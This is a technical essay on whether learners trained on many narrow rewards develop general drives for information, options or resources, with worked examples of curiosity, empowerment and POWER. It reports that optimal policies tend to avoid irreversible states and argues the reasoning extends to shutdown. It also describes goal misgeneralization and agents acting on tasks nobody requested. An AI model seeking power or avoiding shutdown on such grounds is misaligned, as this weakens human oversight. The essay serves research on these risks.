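# Whether learners trained on many specific rewards acquire general drives

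## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. The reward is usually for one specific outcome, such as winning a game or placing a plate in a rack. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and evolutionary theory have asked whether a learner that gets many such rewards comes to pursue something broader that helped it get them all, such as information, control over its surroundings, or a stock of resources.

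A household robot could be trained with rewards for a hundred different chores, one a day. Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, built something close to this in simulation. They drew a hundred activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and gave each a formal goal condition that the simulator can check. The two learning algorithms they tried did poorly, so a robot that has mastered all hundred is an idealisation. On most days, such a robot would have had to keep its battery charged, find things and open cupboards. The question is what it would want, if anything, on the next day if nobody set it a task. It might stand still, wash yesterday's dishes again, or go round the house opening cupboards and looking inside with nothing to look for. Only the last would suggest that training had made it want information for its own sake, and even that would need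 checking.

### Reward, policy, value and goal

A reward, strictly, is the scalar signal that a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour: a 1 when the plate reaches the rack, say, and a 0 at every other moment. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to situations, and a narrow reward is one for a single specific outcome. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions from what it observes and remembers ("wet plate in hand, rack in front: reach out"). Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

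$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

A value function is a learned estimate of this return from a given state or action. Suppose the robot must open a drawer, take out a spoon and lay it on the table, and receives a reward of 1 only for the last step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 1 when the robot is holding the spoon, 0.9 when the drawer is open with the spoon still inside, and 0.81 when the drawer is closed. Opening the drawer earns no reward, so its value comes entirely from the reward predicted to follow.

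Primary reward comes directly from the reward function. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) gives eating, drinking and escape as examples in animals. Learned reward comes from prediction, because in many algorithms a rise in the predicted return itself acts as a reward. Once the robot has learned to predict return from an open drawer, opening one makes it more likely to pull drawers open again, even before any spoon reaches the table. Psychologists call a stimulus that has become rewarding in this way a conditioned reinforcer.

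A goal is final if a learner pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the learner pursues it because it leads to something else. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, describe a child who loves tennis and cycles to the tennis court, but does not much like cycling. The cycling is instrumental, and would probably stop if somebody offered the child a lift. They also distinguish whether a goal is instrumental from where the motive originates. A child who does homework to get a dream job later is acting for their own reasons, but still treats the homework as a means.

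A learner's final goal can differ from its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows this clearly with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent was rewarded only for touching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The agent had learned to do something else even though the reward function was exactly what its designers intended. We therefore need experiments to find out what a trained learner pursues, even when we know what its reward function strengthened during training.

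### Where a general drive could sit

A general drive could be in the reward function itself. If the robot's makers add a small reward for each cupboard it sees into for the first time, they have given it an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for the activity itself rather than for a task outcome. Barto reviews evidence that animals have similar rewards. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles that yielded no food. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring leads to other rewards. In Barto's account, the "agent" of reinforcement learning is only the part of an animal that learns from reward, and another part of the same nervous system produces the reward signal. A drive in that other part belongs to the animal, but it was created by evolution, or by a designer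 in the case of a machine, rather than by the learner's own experience.

A drive could also sit in what the learner builds up from its rewards: the value function, or the habits of the policy. Training on a hundred chores that begin with opening cupboards might lead the learner to place a high value on open cupboards themselves, or might only give it a habit of opening them. An agent's habits and its value function can conflict. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated value, and Langosco and colleagues found that the value estimate was highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right, through the wall and away from the point where its value estimate was highest.

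Lastly, a drive could be an explicit goal that the learner plans with. Such a robot would have a model of the house and an objective like "know what is in every cupboard", and would search for a sequence of actions to achieve it. Animal psychologists have two standard tests for distinguishing this kind of control from habit. The first is devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food, gave them free access to that flavour for 45 minutes, and then counted their presses while the lever delivered nothing. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after filling up on a different flavour, so their pressing depended on the current value of the outcome, whereas a habit would have continued regardless. The second test, described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*,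 is contingency degradation. The experimenter gives the animal food whether or not it presses, and an animal that tracks the link between action and outcome presses less.

The location matters because it determines what would make the behaviour stop. According to Barto, the opportunity to explore keeps motivating an animal without being paired with food again, whereas a learned reward loses its power unless the primary reward it predicts keeps following it. A robot that opens cupboards because of a learned value should therefore stop after enough unrewarded attempts, provided it is still learning. A robot with a built-in reward for novelty would continue as long as it found anything new. If the robot were following an explicit goal, it could stop as soon as somebody replaced that goal.

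### A criterion in two parts

From here on, "general drive" means a tendency that appears across tasks, including tasks the learner never trained on, and that persists where it is useless or counterproductive, despite the learner having enough information to detect this.

A robot that plans well but has no aim beyond its current chore shows why the second test is needed. If it has to fetch a pan and doesn't know where the pan is, it opens cupboards. Before a long job, it charges its battery. It does both as readily on a new chore as on an old one, because the same reasoning applies, so someone who watched it only at work might call it curious. But if it is told that the pan is on the stove, it walks past the cupboards, and without a chore it has no reason to open anything. This is instrumental calculation, the pursuit of a means only because present reasoning shows that it serves the current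 goal. It passes the first test and fails the second, while habits tend to do the reverse. A robot that always reaches for the left-hand cupboard in one kitchen may keep doing so after somebody empties it, and do nothing comparable in another house.

The clause about information is needed because ignorance can look like a drive. A robot that opens a cupboard because it doesn't know the pan is on the stove is making a reasonable mistake. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with experiments on people in *The evaluation of devaluation*. If the experimenter's devaluation is too weak, the outcome keeps some of its value and goal-directed action looks like habit.

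Two experiments with keys show how hard it is to meet the whole criterion. In the first, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in a maze, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest. It persisted in this even though half the keys could never open anything and the detour delayed its reward. It is much less clear whether the agent had the information that the extra keys were useless. The surplus was visible on the screen, but keys had never been plentiful in training, and the agent had had no chance to learn that a spare one is worthless.

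The information condition is easier to defend in the second experiment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, and its prompt explained what keys and doors were. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. Some of those moves would have gone that way by chance, so the model's tendency to go for keys is probably weaker than the three-quarters figure suggests. Mostly the model behaved as a planner would, and a tendency to go for keys in one kind of grid is much narrower than a general drive for resources.

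The hundred-and-first day has a close counterpart in robotics. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six robot policies that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movement. Each was placed in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks and given an empty instruction. All six started moving in every one of 200 episodes, and five went on to complete a task that nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94% of episodes depending on the policy. Each policy fell back on one or two tasks, such as putting the bowl on the plate, which is closer to repeating a familiar chore than to exploring, even if it looks like wanting something. The training data may also explain the behaviour, because the policies learned by imitating demonstrations, none of which showed a robot holding still. They did not learn from rewards, so the parallel is loose. When the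 experimenters retrained one policy with some examples of holding still, it stopped completing tasks on empty or meaningless instructions.

Language models show a similar momentum. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents mid-task, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let them ask for clarification. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, GPT-5.6-Sol acted instead of asking in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when the previous steps suggested an obvious next one, and 28.9% when the next step was still a real choice. A drive that needed no task should not depend so heavily on whether a half-finished task suggests the next step.

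Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six language models without a task, three times each, for ten cycles per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 built projects in every run, while Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to questions about its own nature. At least some of this behavior was instruction-following rather than a sign of a general drive, because the prompt that assigned no task also described the models as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed them to choose what to explore.

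### Compression, and three kinds of variety

One reason to expect general drives is compression, the replacement of many separate rules by one shorter rule that yields the same or nearly the same behaviour. A hundred rules of the form "for soup, look for the pot; for laundry, look for the basket" take more space to write down than "look inside whatever is closed". If training favours short policies, the robot may end up with the single rule. But the planner's rule, "find whatever the current chore requires", is also short and also covers all hundred chores, and it prompts no searching when there is no chore. Compression alone therefore does not favour the drive over the planner's calculation, and the two rules may differ only on days that training never included.

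How much there is to compress depends on what varied during training, and "many tasks" can mean very different things. An environment is a place and the way it works. A reward function defines what counts as success there. A task combines the two with a starting state and often an instruction. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, varied only the environment. They used six small grid worlds that differed in which two corners held a box of food, and they always measured success by the amount eaten. Jang and colleagues varied only the goal, with ten goals in a kitchen that had one layout. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, varied both, with 1,000 activities in 50 scenes.

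If the robot does a hundred chores in one unchanging kitchen, it needs to learn only once where the pans are, and looking around after that doesn't help. But if it does the same chore in a different kitchen each day, it benefits from looking around every time.

A long list of tasks can also contain little variation. *LangForce (2026)* describes a robot policy that never received an instruction during training and still succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did. The training and test scenes were so alike that the view of the table almost determined the task. In CoinRun, by contrast, there were many different levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to go and get it.

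## How curiosity and empowerment are defined and measured

Engineers often encourage an agent to explore by adding a reward for it. To write that reward, they have to define curiosity or control exactly, and different formulas lead to different behaviour. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching places it has rarely visited and a robot rewarded for its own learning progress would both open cupboards, but they would stop at different points. The formulas therefore suggest what to look for in a learner that received only narrow rewards.

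### Four formulas for curiosity

The simplest formula rewards rarity. If $N(s)$ is the number of times the learner has been in state $s$, a common bonus is

$$r = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus relative to other rewards. With $\beta = 1$, the household robot earns 1 the first time it looks into a cupboard, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. Exact counts break down when the learner sees through a camera, because no two images are quite alike and every count stays at one. One remedy, which Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, trace to work from 2016, is to learn a probability density over the states visited so far. An improbable state then counts as a rare one.

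A second formula rewards surprise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained a network $f$ to predict what the agent would observe after each action, and rewarded the agent for the network's error:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ is a function that reduces the next observation to a short list of numbers. Suppose the list has one entry for plates and one for cups, and the robot predicts 0.5 for each before it opens a cupboard. It finds plates but no cups, so the true values are 1 and 0 and the reward is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Once it has learned to predict 0.9 and 0.1, opening the same cupboard gives a reward of only 0.02.

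Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces the learner's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which comes to $\log_2 n$ bits when there are $n$ equally likely possibilities. If $\Theta$ is whatever the learner is unsure about, the reward is

$$r = H(\Theta \mid \text{past}) - H(\Theta \mid \text{past, new observation})$$

Suppose the pan is in one of four cupboards, all equally likely, so the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the first cupboard is empty, three possibilities remain, the uncertainty falls to 1.58 bits, and the robot earns 0.42 bits. If the pan is there, it earns the full 2 bits. The expected reward for opening the first cupboard is therefore $\tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac34 \times 0.42 \approx 0.81$ bits. After finding three empty cupboards, a robot rewarded only for reducing uncertainty about the pan's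 location would leave the fourth shut, because the pan must be there, whereas a robot with a visit-count bonus would open it.

This quantity takes too much computation to calculate exactly for a large neural network. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) used several substitutes in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, the simplest of which is disagreement. They trained five predictors on different samples of the same experience and rewarded the agent with the variance of their predictions. If the five predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for "cups", the reward is 0.04, and it falls to zero once they all agree.

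The last formula rewards learning progress, the drop in prediction error $e$ as the learner improves:

$$r_t = e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}$$

In the version that Keller and colleagues tested, the "old" error comes from a copy of the predictor that lags behind the current one. If the copy predicts the contents of a drawer with an error of 0.5 and the current predictor with an error of 0.3, the reward for opening the drawer is 0.2. When the two errors are equal, the reward is zero, whether the predictions are perfect or poor.

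### The noisy television

That last case matters because rewarding prediction error has a well-known failure. If the robot finds a television that jumps to one of eight channels at random whenever it presses a button, it can never learn to predict the next channel. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model leaves an expected surprise equal to the entropy of the outcome, here 3 bits per press, and the robot can collect that reward forever. It may therefore stay in front of the television and never get to the cupboards.

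Burda and colleagues placed an agent with a curiosity bonus in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where it normally learned to reach a goal in the farthest room. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. One of the two sets of features they used keeps mainly what helps to identify the agent's own last action, which in principle should screen out noise the agent doesn't influence. It helped little here because the agent's own action changed the channel. They add that the same problem can arise without true randomness, because a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of the world can make something look just as unpredictable.

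Information gain avoids the trap in principle. Once the robot knows that all eight channels are equally likely, it learns almost nothing from another press. Disagreement should fade as well, since predictors with enough data converge on the same average, and learning progress averages out at zero because the error stops falling. All of this holds for ideal versions, but with little data, five predictors can keep disagreeing about pure noise for some time, and a noisy error estimate can look like progress. Visit counts avoid the trap only if the pictures repeat, so they work for eight channels, which soon become familiar, but not for a screen of static, which never shows the same picture twice.

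A learner that stays at the television is probably responding to surprise, while one that tries it for a while and moves on is closer to seeking information. A learner that ignores it from the start might have no curiosity or might be seeking control.

### Empowerment

Control has its own measure. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions go in at one end, its later sensor readings come out at the other, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel, the most information that the actions could carry into the readings. For a horizon of $n$ steps from state $s$:

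$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I(A;S)$ equals $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, the variety of outcomes minus the variety that remains once the actions are known. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over every way of choosing the actions, so it depends on the agent's situation, body and sensors, not on what the agent does.

In a deterministic world the actions fix the outcome, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and empowerment is the maximum of $H(S)$. If the agent can reach $K$ outcomes that it can distinguish with its sensors, with two rooms that look identical counting as one outcome, then $H(S)$ is highest when all $K$ are equally likely. The agent can achieve this by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among them at random, which gives an empowerment of $\log_2 K$.

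Take a robot in a building of long, narrow corridors. At each step it can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. At a dead end it can stay or step out, which makes two outcomes and 1 bit. At a crossroads it has five outcomes, or 2.32 bits. Over longer horizons the numbers are:

| Steps ahead | Squares reachable from a dead end | Empowerment | Squares reachable from a crossroads | Empowerment |
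|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| 5 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 21 | 4.39 bits |

Random outcomes add to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can control them. If a television changes channel regardless of what a robot does, the robot has no empowerment over the screen, however varied the pictures are. If the robot has a button that changes the channel, it has some empowerment, but at most 1 bit per step, because it can only press or not press.

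Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment alone to control a cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, the controller pushed the cart left or right, choosing the push that led to higher empowerment, measured as how much the pushes over the next ten steps could influence the pole's angle. It balanced the pole, although nobody had specified balancing as a goal. This happened because a pole that has tipped too far will fall whatever the cart does, so empowerment from there is zero.

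An agent can have control without using it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish potential empowerment, which is the capacity defined above, from effective empowerment, which is the influence that a set of behaviours exerts. In their example, one hiker climbs to a summit because many trails lead down from it and stays there, while another keeps setting off down different trails. The hiker who stays on the summit would not look curious. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, state that the measure is not meant to produce exploration, because an agent that has high empowerment but knows little about its surroundings has no reason to find out more. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent can do well by staying in a small area with many states to switch between.

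High empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can do anything useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes a case where a person can either flip pixels on a board or walk into one of several rooms, depending on what a robot assistant allows. All the person's possible goals are in the rooms. With $m$ pixels, $N$ rooms and $T$ steps, empowerment over the whole trajectory is $T\log_2(m+1)$ bits for flipping pixels and $\log_2(NT+1)$ bits for walking. With 15 pixels, 3 rooms and 5 steps, the person has 20 bits of empowerment when they can only flip pixels, which achieves none of their goals, and 4 bits when they can walk into a room and reach any goal.

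Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with a finite number of states, a state's potential empowerment sets a lower bound on how well the agent can adapt to a reward it learns about only later, provided that the possible rewards are spread evenly in all directions. If they are not, a highly empowered state may give no advantage, and in a continuous world empowerment can grow without limit while the advantage stays arbitrarily small.

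### Resources

Nobody has a comparably settled formula for measuring resource acquisition. Most experimenters choose an item and count how many the learner collects, as Langosco and colleagues did with surplus keys. The count is easy to check, but choosing the item assumes in advance what the learner will treat as a resource. Game scores are a less direct measure. Craftax Classic, a survival game that Keller and colleagues used, gives credit for achievements that require gathering materials, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, but also for waking up, so a high score need not mean the learner gathered much.

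The more principled approach treats a resource as a source of options. Klyubin and colleagues describe the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and the money in a bank account this way, since each expands what the organism can do next. POWER, a state's average optimal value over many reward functions, uses a similar idea.

But more resources do not always give an agent more options. Suppose that a robot in a corridor open at both ends spends one unit of charge per move, looks five steps ahead, and senses only its position. With two units it can reach 5 squares, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. With five units it can reach 11 squares, or 3.46 bits, and with five hundred it can still reach only 11. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore charge up to five units and gain nothing from a sixth. To keep charging beyond that, the robot would need a longer horizon or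 a drive to accumulate that empowerment does not describe.

### What agents do on these signals alone

In the experiments that follow, researchers built the drive into the agents. The success of a built-in drive is not evidence that the drive would form on its own. The nine-room maze suggests an obstacle. Burda and colleagues trained an agent there on the goal reward alone, and it never reached the goal in any trial. It never received a reward that could have strengthened exploring, so the drive that would have helped it most could not develop.

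The same team ran the first large test of curiosity as the only reward. They trained agents on prediction error in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only for evaluation. With the better of two feature sets, the curious agent outscored one that acted randomly in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., one agent discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

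An observer who didn't know the reward could mistake some of this behaviour for a drive to survive. The agents avoided dying even though the experimenters had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. Death returned them to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict, so it earned them little reward. The scores are also an uncertain measure of curiosity. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange novelty to lead players through the game, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than random play.

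By 2026, there were many rival formulas. Keller and colleagues tested 24 of them in the same learning system: nine for curiosity, four that reward broad coverage of states, and eleven for what they call competency, including four versions of empowerment. Each agent explored without a task and built a predictive model of its world. A separate policy then practised a task inside that model and was scored on it. On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of the formulas led to policies that performed as well as an agent trained on the task itself. In Craftax, the best formula reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance, and many of the coverage and competency formulas did no better than random exploration.

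Curiosity was the strongest family overall, but no single formula was best everywhere. Plain prediction error, the formula most vulnerable to the noisy television problem, did very well in Craftax before any practice with the game's reward. After 500,000 steps of practice with that reward, the best agent was one that had explored with Never Give Up, a formula that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. It scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. Results were mixed in a simulated kitchen, where one formula produced a model good enough to operate the microwave every time, but none led to a policy that could open the hinged cabinet.

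Empowerment's poor results in this comparison are weak evidence about Klyubin and colleagues' definition, because Keller and colleagues used approximations that mostly covered only one step into the future, and some left out the maximisation over actions. Keller and colleagues suspect that the competency formulas did poorly because mutual information is hard to estimate from images.

Where researchers can calculate empowerment more directly, it produces striking behaviour that depends heavily on what the agent senses and which other agents are present. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each controlled by an agent that sought influence over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other down. When they were about equally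 strong, both could stand upright together. The researchers also simulated a flock of 125 agents, each seeking influence over its own heading. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, whereas ordinary flocking rules would have aligned all the agents.

All these tests measure what a drive achieves. Researchers can also check whether a drive resembles anything in an animal. Some have proposed empowerment as an account of human play. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed comparison with fruit flies. The data came from nine flies, each held by the head and walking on a floating ball in the dark. In a small region of the fly's brain, activity 15 to 8 seconds before a turn predicted its direction with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The team trained 20 policies in a simulated fly body, each on a different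 intrinsic reward, and tested them in a virtual version of the same setup.

Nine of the 20 never turned, or turned only one way. DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), a relative of effective empowerment, matched the flies most closely. It gives the agent a random label at the start of each episode and rewards it for varying its actions and for reaching states from which a second network can predict the label. Activity in the agent's network predicted turns with 82.1% accuracy. This was well above the flies' figure, but the agent's turns were also easier to predict from its movements alone (74.7%, against 60.5% for the flies), and the ratio of the two accuracies was the same as in the flies. With Never Give Up, network activity predicted turns with 65.4% accuracy, which was closer to the flies' figure, but the ratio did not match.

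DIAYN also reproduced the way individual flies differ in how strongly they favour left or right. Part of that variation comes from the set-up, because each of its nine test runs kept one label for the full half hour and so behaved like a separate individual. Training also contributed, since an untrained copy on the same schedule varied much less. The failures are harder to interpret because the agents trained with sight and smell in arenas full of obstacles, then took the test with both senses blanked out. A policy may have never turned because the conditions were unfamiliar, rather than because its drive was unlike the fly's.

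## What many rewards have in common: options, resources and information

Whether narrow rewards could produce anything like these built-in drives depends partly on what the rewards have in common, because training can only strengthen behavior that is rewarded. Options, resources and information help with many tasks, but how much they help depends on when the learner finds out what its reward is. An example with two rooms shows this.

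### Two rooms

A robot stands in a hallway with two doors, each of which locks once the robot goes through. Room A contains one chore and room B contains two, and the robot will do one chore and stop. The reward for each chore is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The reward in room A averages 1/2, and the larger of the two rewards in room B averages 2/3. In general, the largest of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$.

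Suppose the robot already knows all three rewards before it leaves the hallway. It goes to whichever room has the best chore and earns 3/4 on average. Each chore is equally likely to be the best and two of them are in B, so it goes to B two times in three. This doesn't show a preference for B itself, because the robot goes to A whenever the best chore is there. A robot that always went to B would earn only 2/3 on average.

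If the robot learns the rewards only after it enters a room, room A is worth 1/2, because the robot has to accept the reward for the one chore there. Room B is worth 2/3, because the robot can pick the better of two. It should therefore enter B every time, and the second chore is worth 1/6. If the robot never learns the rewards, it can't pick the better chore, so B is also worth 1/2 and the second chore is worth nothing.

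Finally, suppose that a notice in the hallway lists the rewards, but reading it carries a penalty. A robot that skips the notice will still learn the rewards on entry, so it enters B and expects 2/3. A robot that reads the notice can choose the best of all three chores and expects 3/4 before the penalty. Reading the notice is therefore worth up to 1/12. It would be worth up to 1/4 if the robot had no other way to learn the rewards.

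| When the robot learns the rewards | Always enter A | Always enter B | Best it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hallway, free | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4, by going to the best chore |
| After entering a room | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3, by entering B |
| Never | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, in either room |
| After entering, or earlier for a cost $c$ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 − $c$, by looking, if $c$ is below 1/12 |

If the robot is trained on thousands of these hallways, with new rewards each time, the behaviour that training favours depends on when it learns the rewards. If it learns them only after entering, training favours keeping options open. If it can give up some reward to see them early, training favours seeking information. If it never learns them, training favours neither. If it knows them from the start, training favours reading the rewards and acting on them, and a fixed preference for B would lower its average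 reward by 1/12 per hallway. These effects depend on the rewards changing between hallways. If each chore had the same reward in every hallway, the robot would learn by trial and error which chore had the highest reward and go straight to it.

Resources work the same way. Suppose the hallway has keys, each of which opens a closet in room B with one more chore in it. If the robot learns the rewards after entering a room, the first key raises the value of B from 2/3 to 3/4, a gain of 1/12. The second key adds 1/20 and the third 1/30, so even a small effort per key stops a planner from gathering many. If the robot already knows the rewards while it is in the hallway, a single key is useful only when its closet holds the best of all four chores, which happens one time in four. If the robot never learns the rewards, the keys are useless.

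*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a general reason to expect information to be useful. An agent that has gathered information can still do whatever it would have done without it, so free information never reduces what the agent can bring about. But information is rarely free. If reading the notice costs more than 1/12, the robot does better not to read it.

A robot that always enters B may still not have a general drive, because a planner that learns the rewards only on entry would do the same. An experimenter could tell the two apart by posting a notice of the rewards in the hallway when the best chore is in A. A planner would go to A, while a robot that had come to want options for their own sake would still go to B. The robot would first need some training in which the notice was useful, because otherwise it might go to B only because it had never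 learned to read the notice.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea of being well placed for many rewards into a measure. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the optimal value of state $s$ under reward function $R$, meaning the return from $s$ if the agent follows the best possible policy. The average optimal value is its mean over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions:

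$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

This has two defects as a measure of control. It includes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can no longer affect, and it tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. POWER corrects both:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

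Suppose the robot repeats its chosen chore forever and earns $r$ each time, starting at the next step. Those rewards add up to $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ at the front of the formula gives $r$. POWER is therefore 1/2 just inside room A and 2/3 just inside room B. Turner and colleagues obtain the same values for a dead end and for a state with two lasting options.

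POWER assumes that the agent knows the reward function from state $s$ onwards, so it corresponds to the case where the robot learns the rewards on entry. Turner and colleagues also study how often an action is optimal when the agent knows the rewards from the start, and the two measures can disagree. Suppose room A had a back door into room B. A robot in A could then do any of the three chores, so POWER would be 3/4 in A and still 2/3 in B. But the best chore is in B two times in three, and going through A to reach it would be a detour. Turner and colleagues use a case with the same numbers to show that the definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal.

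Their main results don't require knowing the distribution of rewards. They compare two states, $s$ and $s'$, where $s$ offers at least as many options in the following sense: by swapping some pairs of states, one can turn everything worth doing from $s'$ into something the agent can do from $s$. Room B passes this test against room A, because one can swap A's chore with either of B's. Now take any distribution with bounded rewards, and consider every distribution $\mathcal D'$ that results from reshuffling which state gets which reward. At least as many of these give more POWER to $s$ as give more to $s'$:

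$$\#\{\mathcal D' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s) > \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s')\}\;\ge\;\#\{\mathcal D' : \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s) < \text{POWER}_{\mathcal D'}(s')\}$$

For example, suppose that only one of the three chores ever earns a reward. A has more POWER if it is the one chore in A, and B has more if it is either of the two in B, so B has more POWER in two of the three possible cases.

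Turner and colleagues prove similar results about which actions are optimal. When an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, most reshufflings of its rewards make it optimal to avoid any particular state that the agent could never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to such a state, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids the nearest ghost, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's score. Turner and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to shutting an agent down.

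These results matter mainly for choices that an agent can't undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient robot that can step back and forth between two rooms therefore gains almost nothing by being in the better one. The results also depend on a fairly exact match between the two sets of options, and Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in the environment can break this match.

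### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its later observations. It is also higher in B than in A. Just inside A, the robot can reach only one outcome, so its empowerment is 0 bits, while in B it can reach two, which gives 1 bit. Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't depend on which rewards the agent might have.

Suppose that every training task rewards only the chore in A, with a reward that varies from 0 to 1. POWER is now 1/2 in A and 0 in B. Empowerment is still 0 bits in A and 1 bit in B, so it favours B, where the robot can never get any reward. A learner trained on this mix should come to prefer A, so a trainer would be wrong to expect it to seek options because they are generally useful. To predict what a set of tasks will favour, we need a measure that takes those tasks into account.

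Turner and colleagues raise two further problems with empowerment. In one example, its value never settles as the number of steps ahead grows, because it alternates between odd and even numbers of steps. It also depends only on the agent's observations at the final step. In another example, an agent can choose an intermediate state and a final state independently in one world, but must take them in fixed pairs in a second. Empowerment is the same in both worlds, but POWER tends to be higher where the choices are independent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring influence over whole sequences of states could probably fix this.

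### Preparing for a reward nobody has named

POWER rates a state by how well an agent could do from there. A related question is how a learner should behave before it has any reward, so that it can adapt quickly once it gets one. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) answers this for DIAYN and similar methods, which learn a set of distinguishable skills.

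"The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning" describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The learner starts with one such distribution, an opponent picks the worst reward function for it, and the learner adapts. Its loss is the reward it still misses plus a penalty for how far it has moved from its starting distribution. The paper proves that the best starting distribution against the worst reward function is the average distribution of the skills that maximise the mutual information between skill and state.

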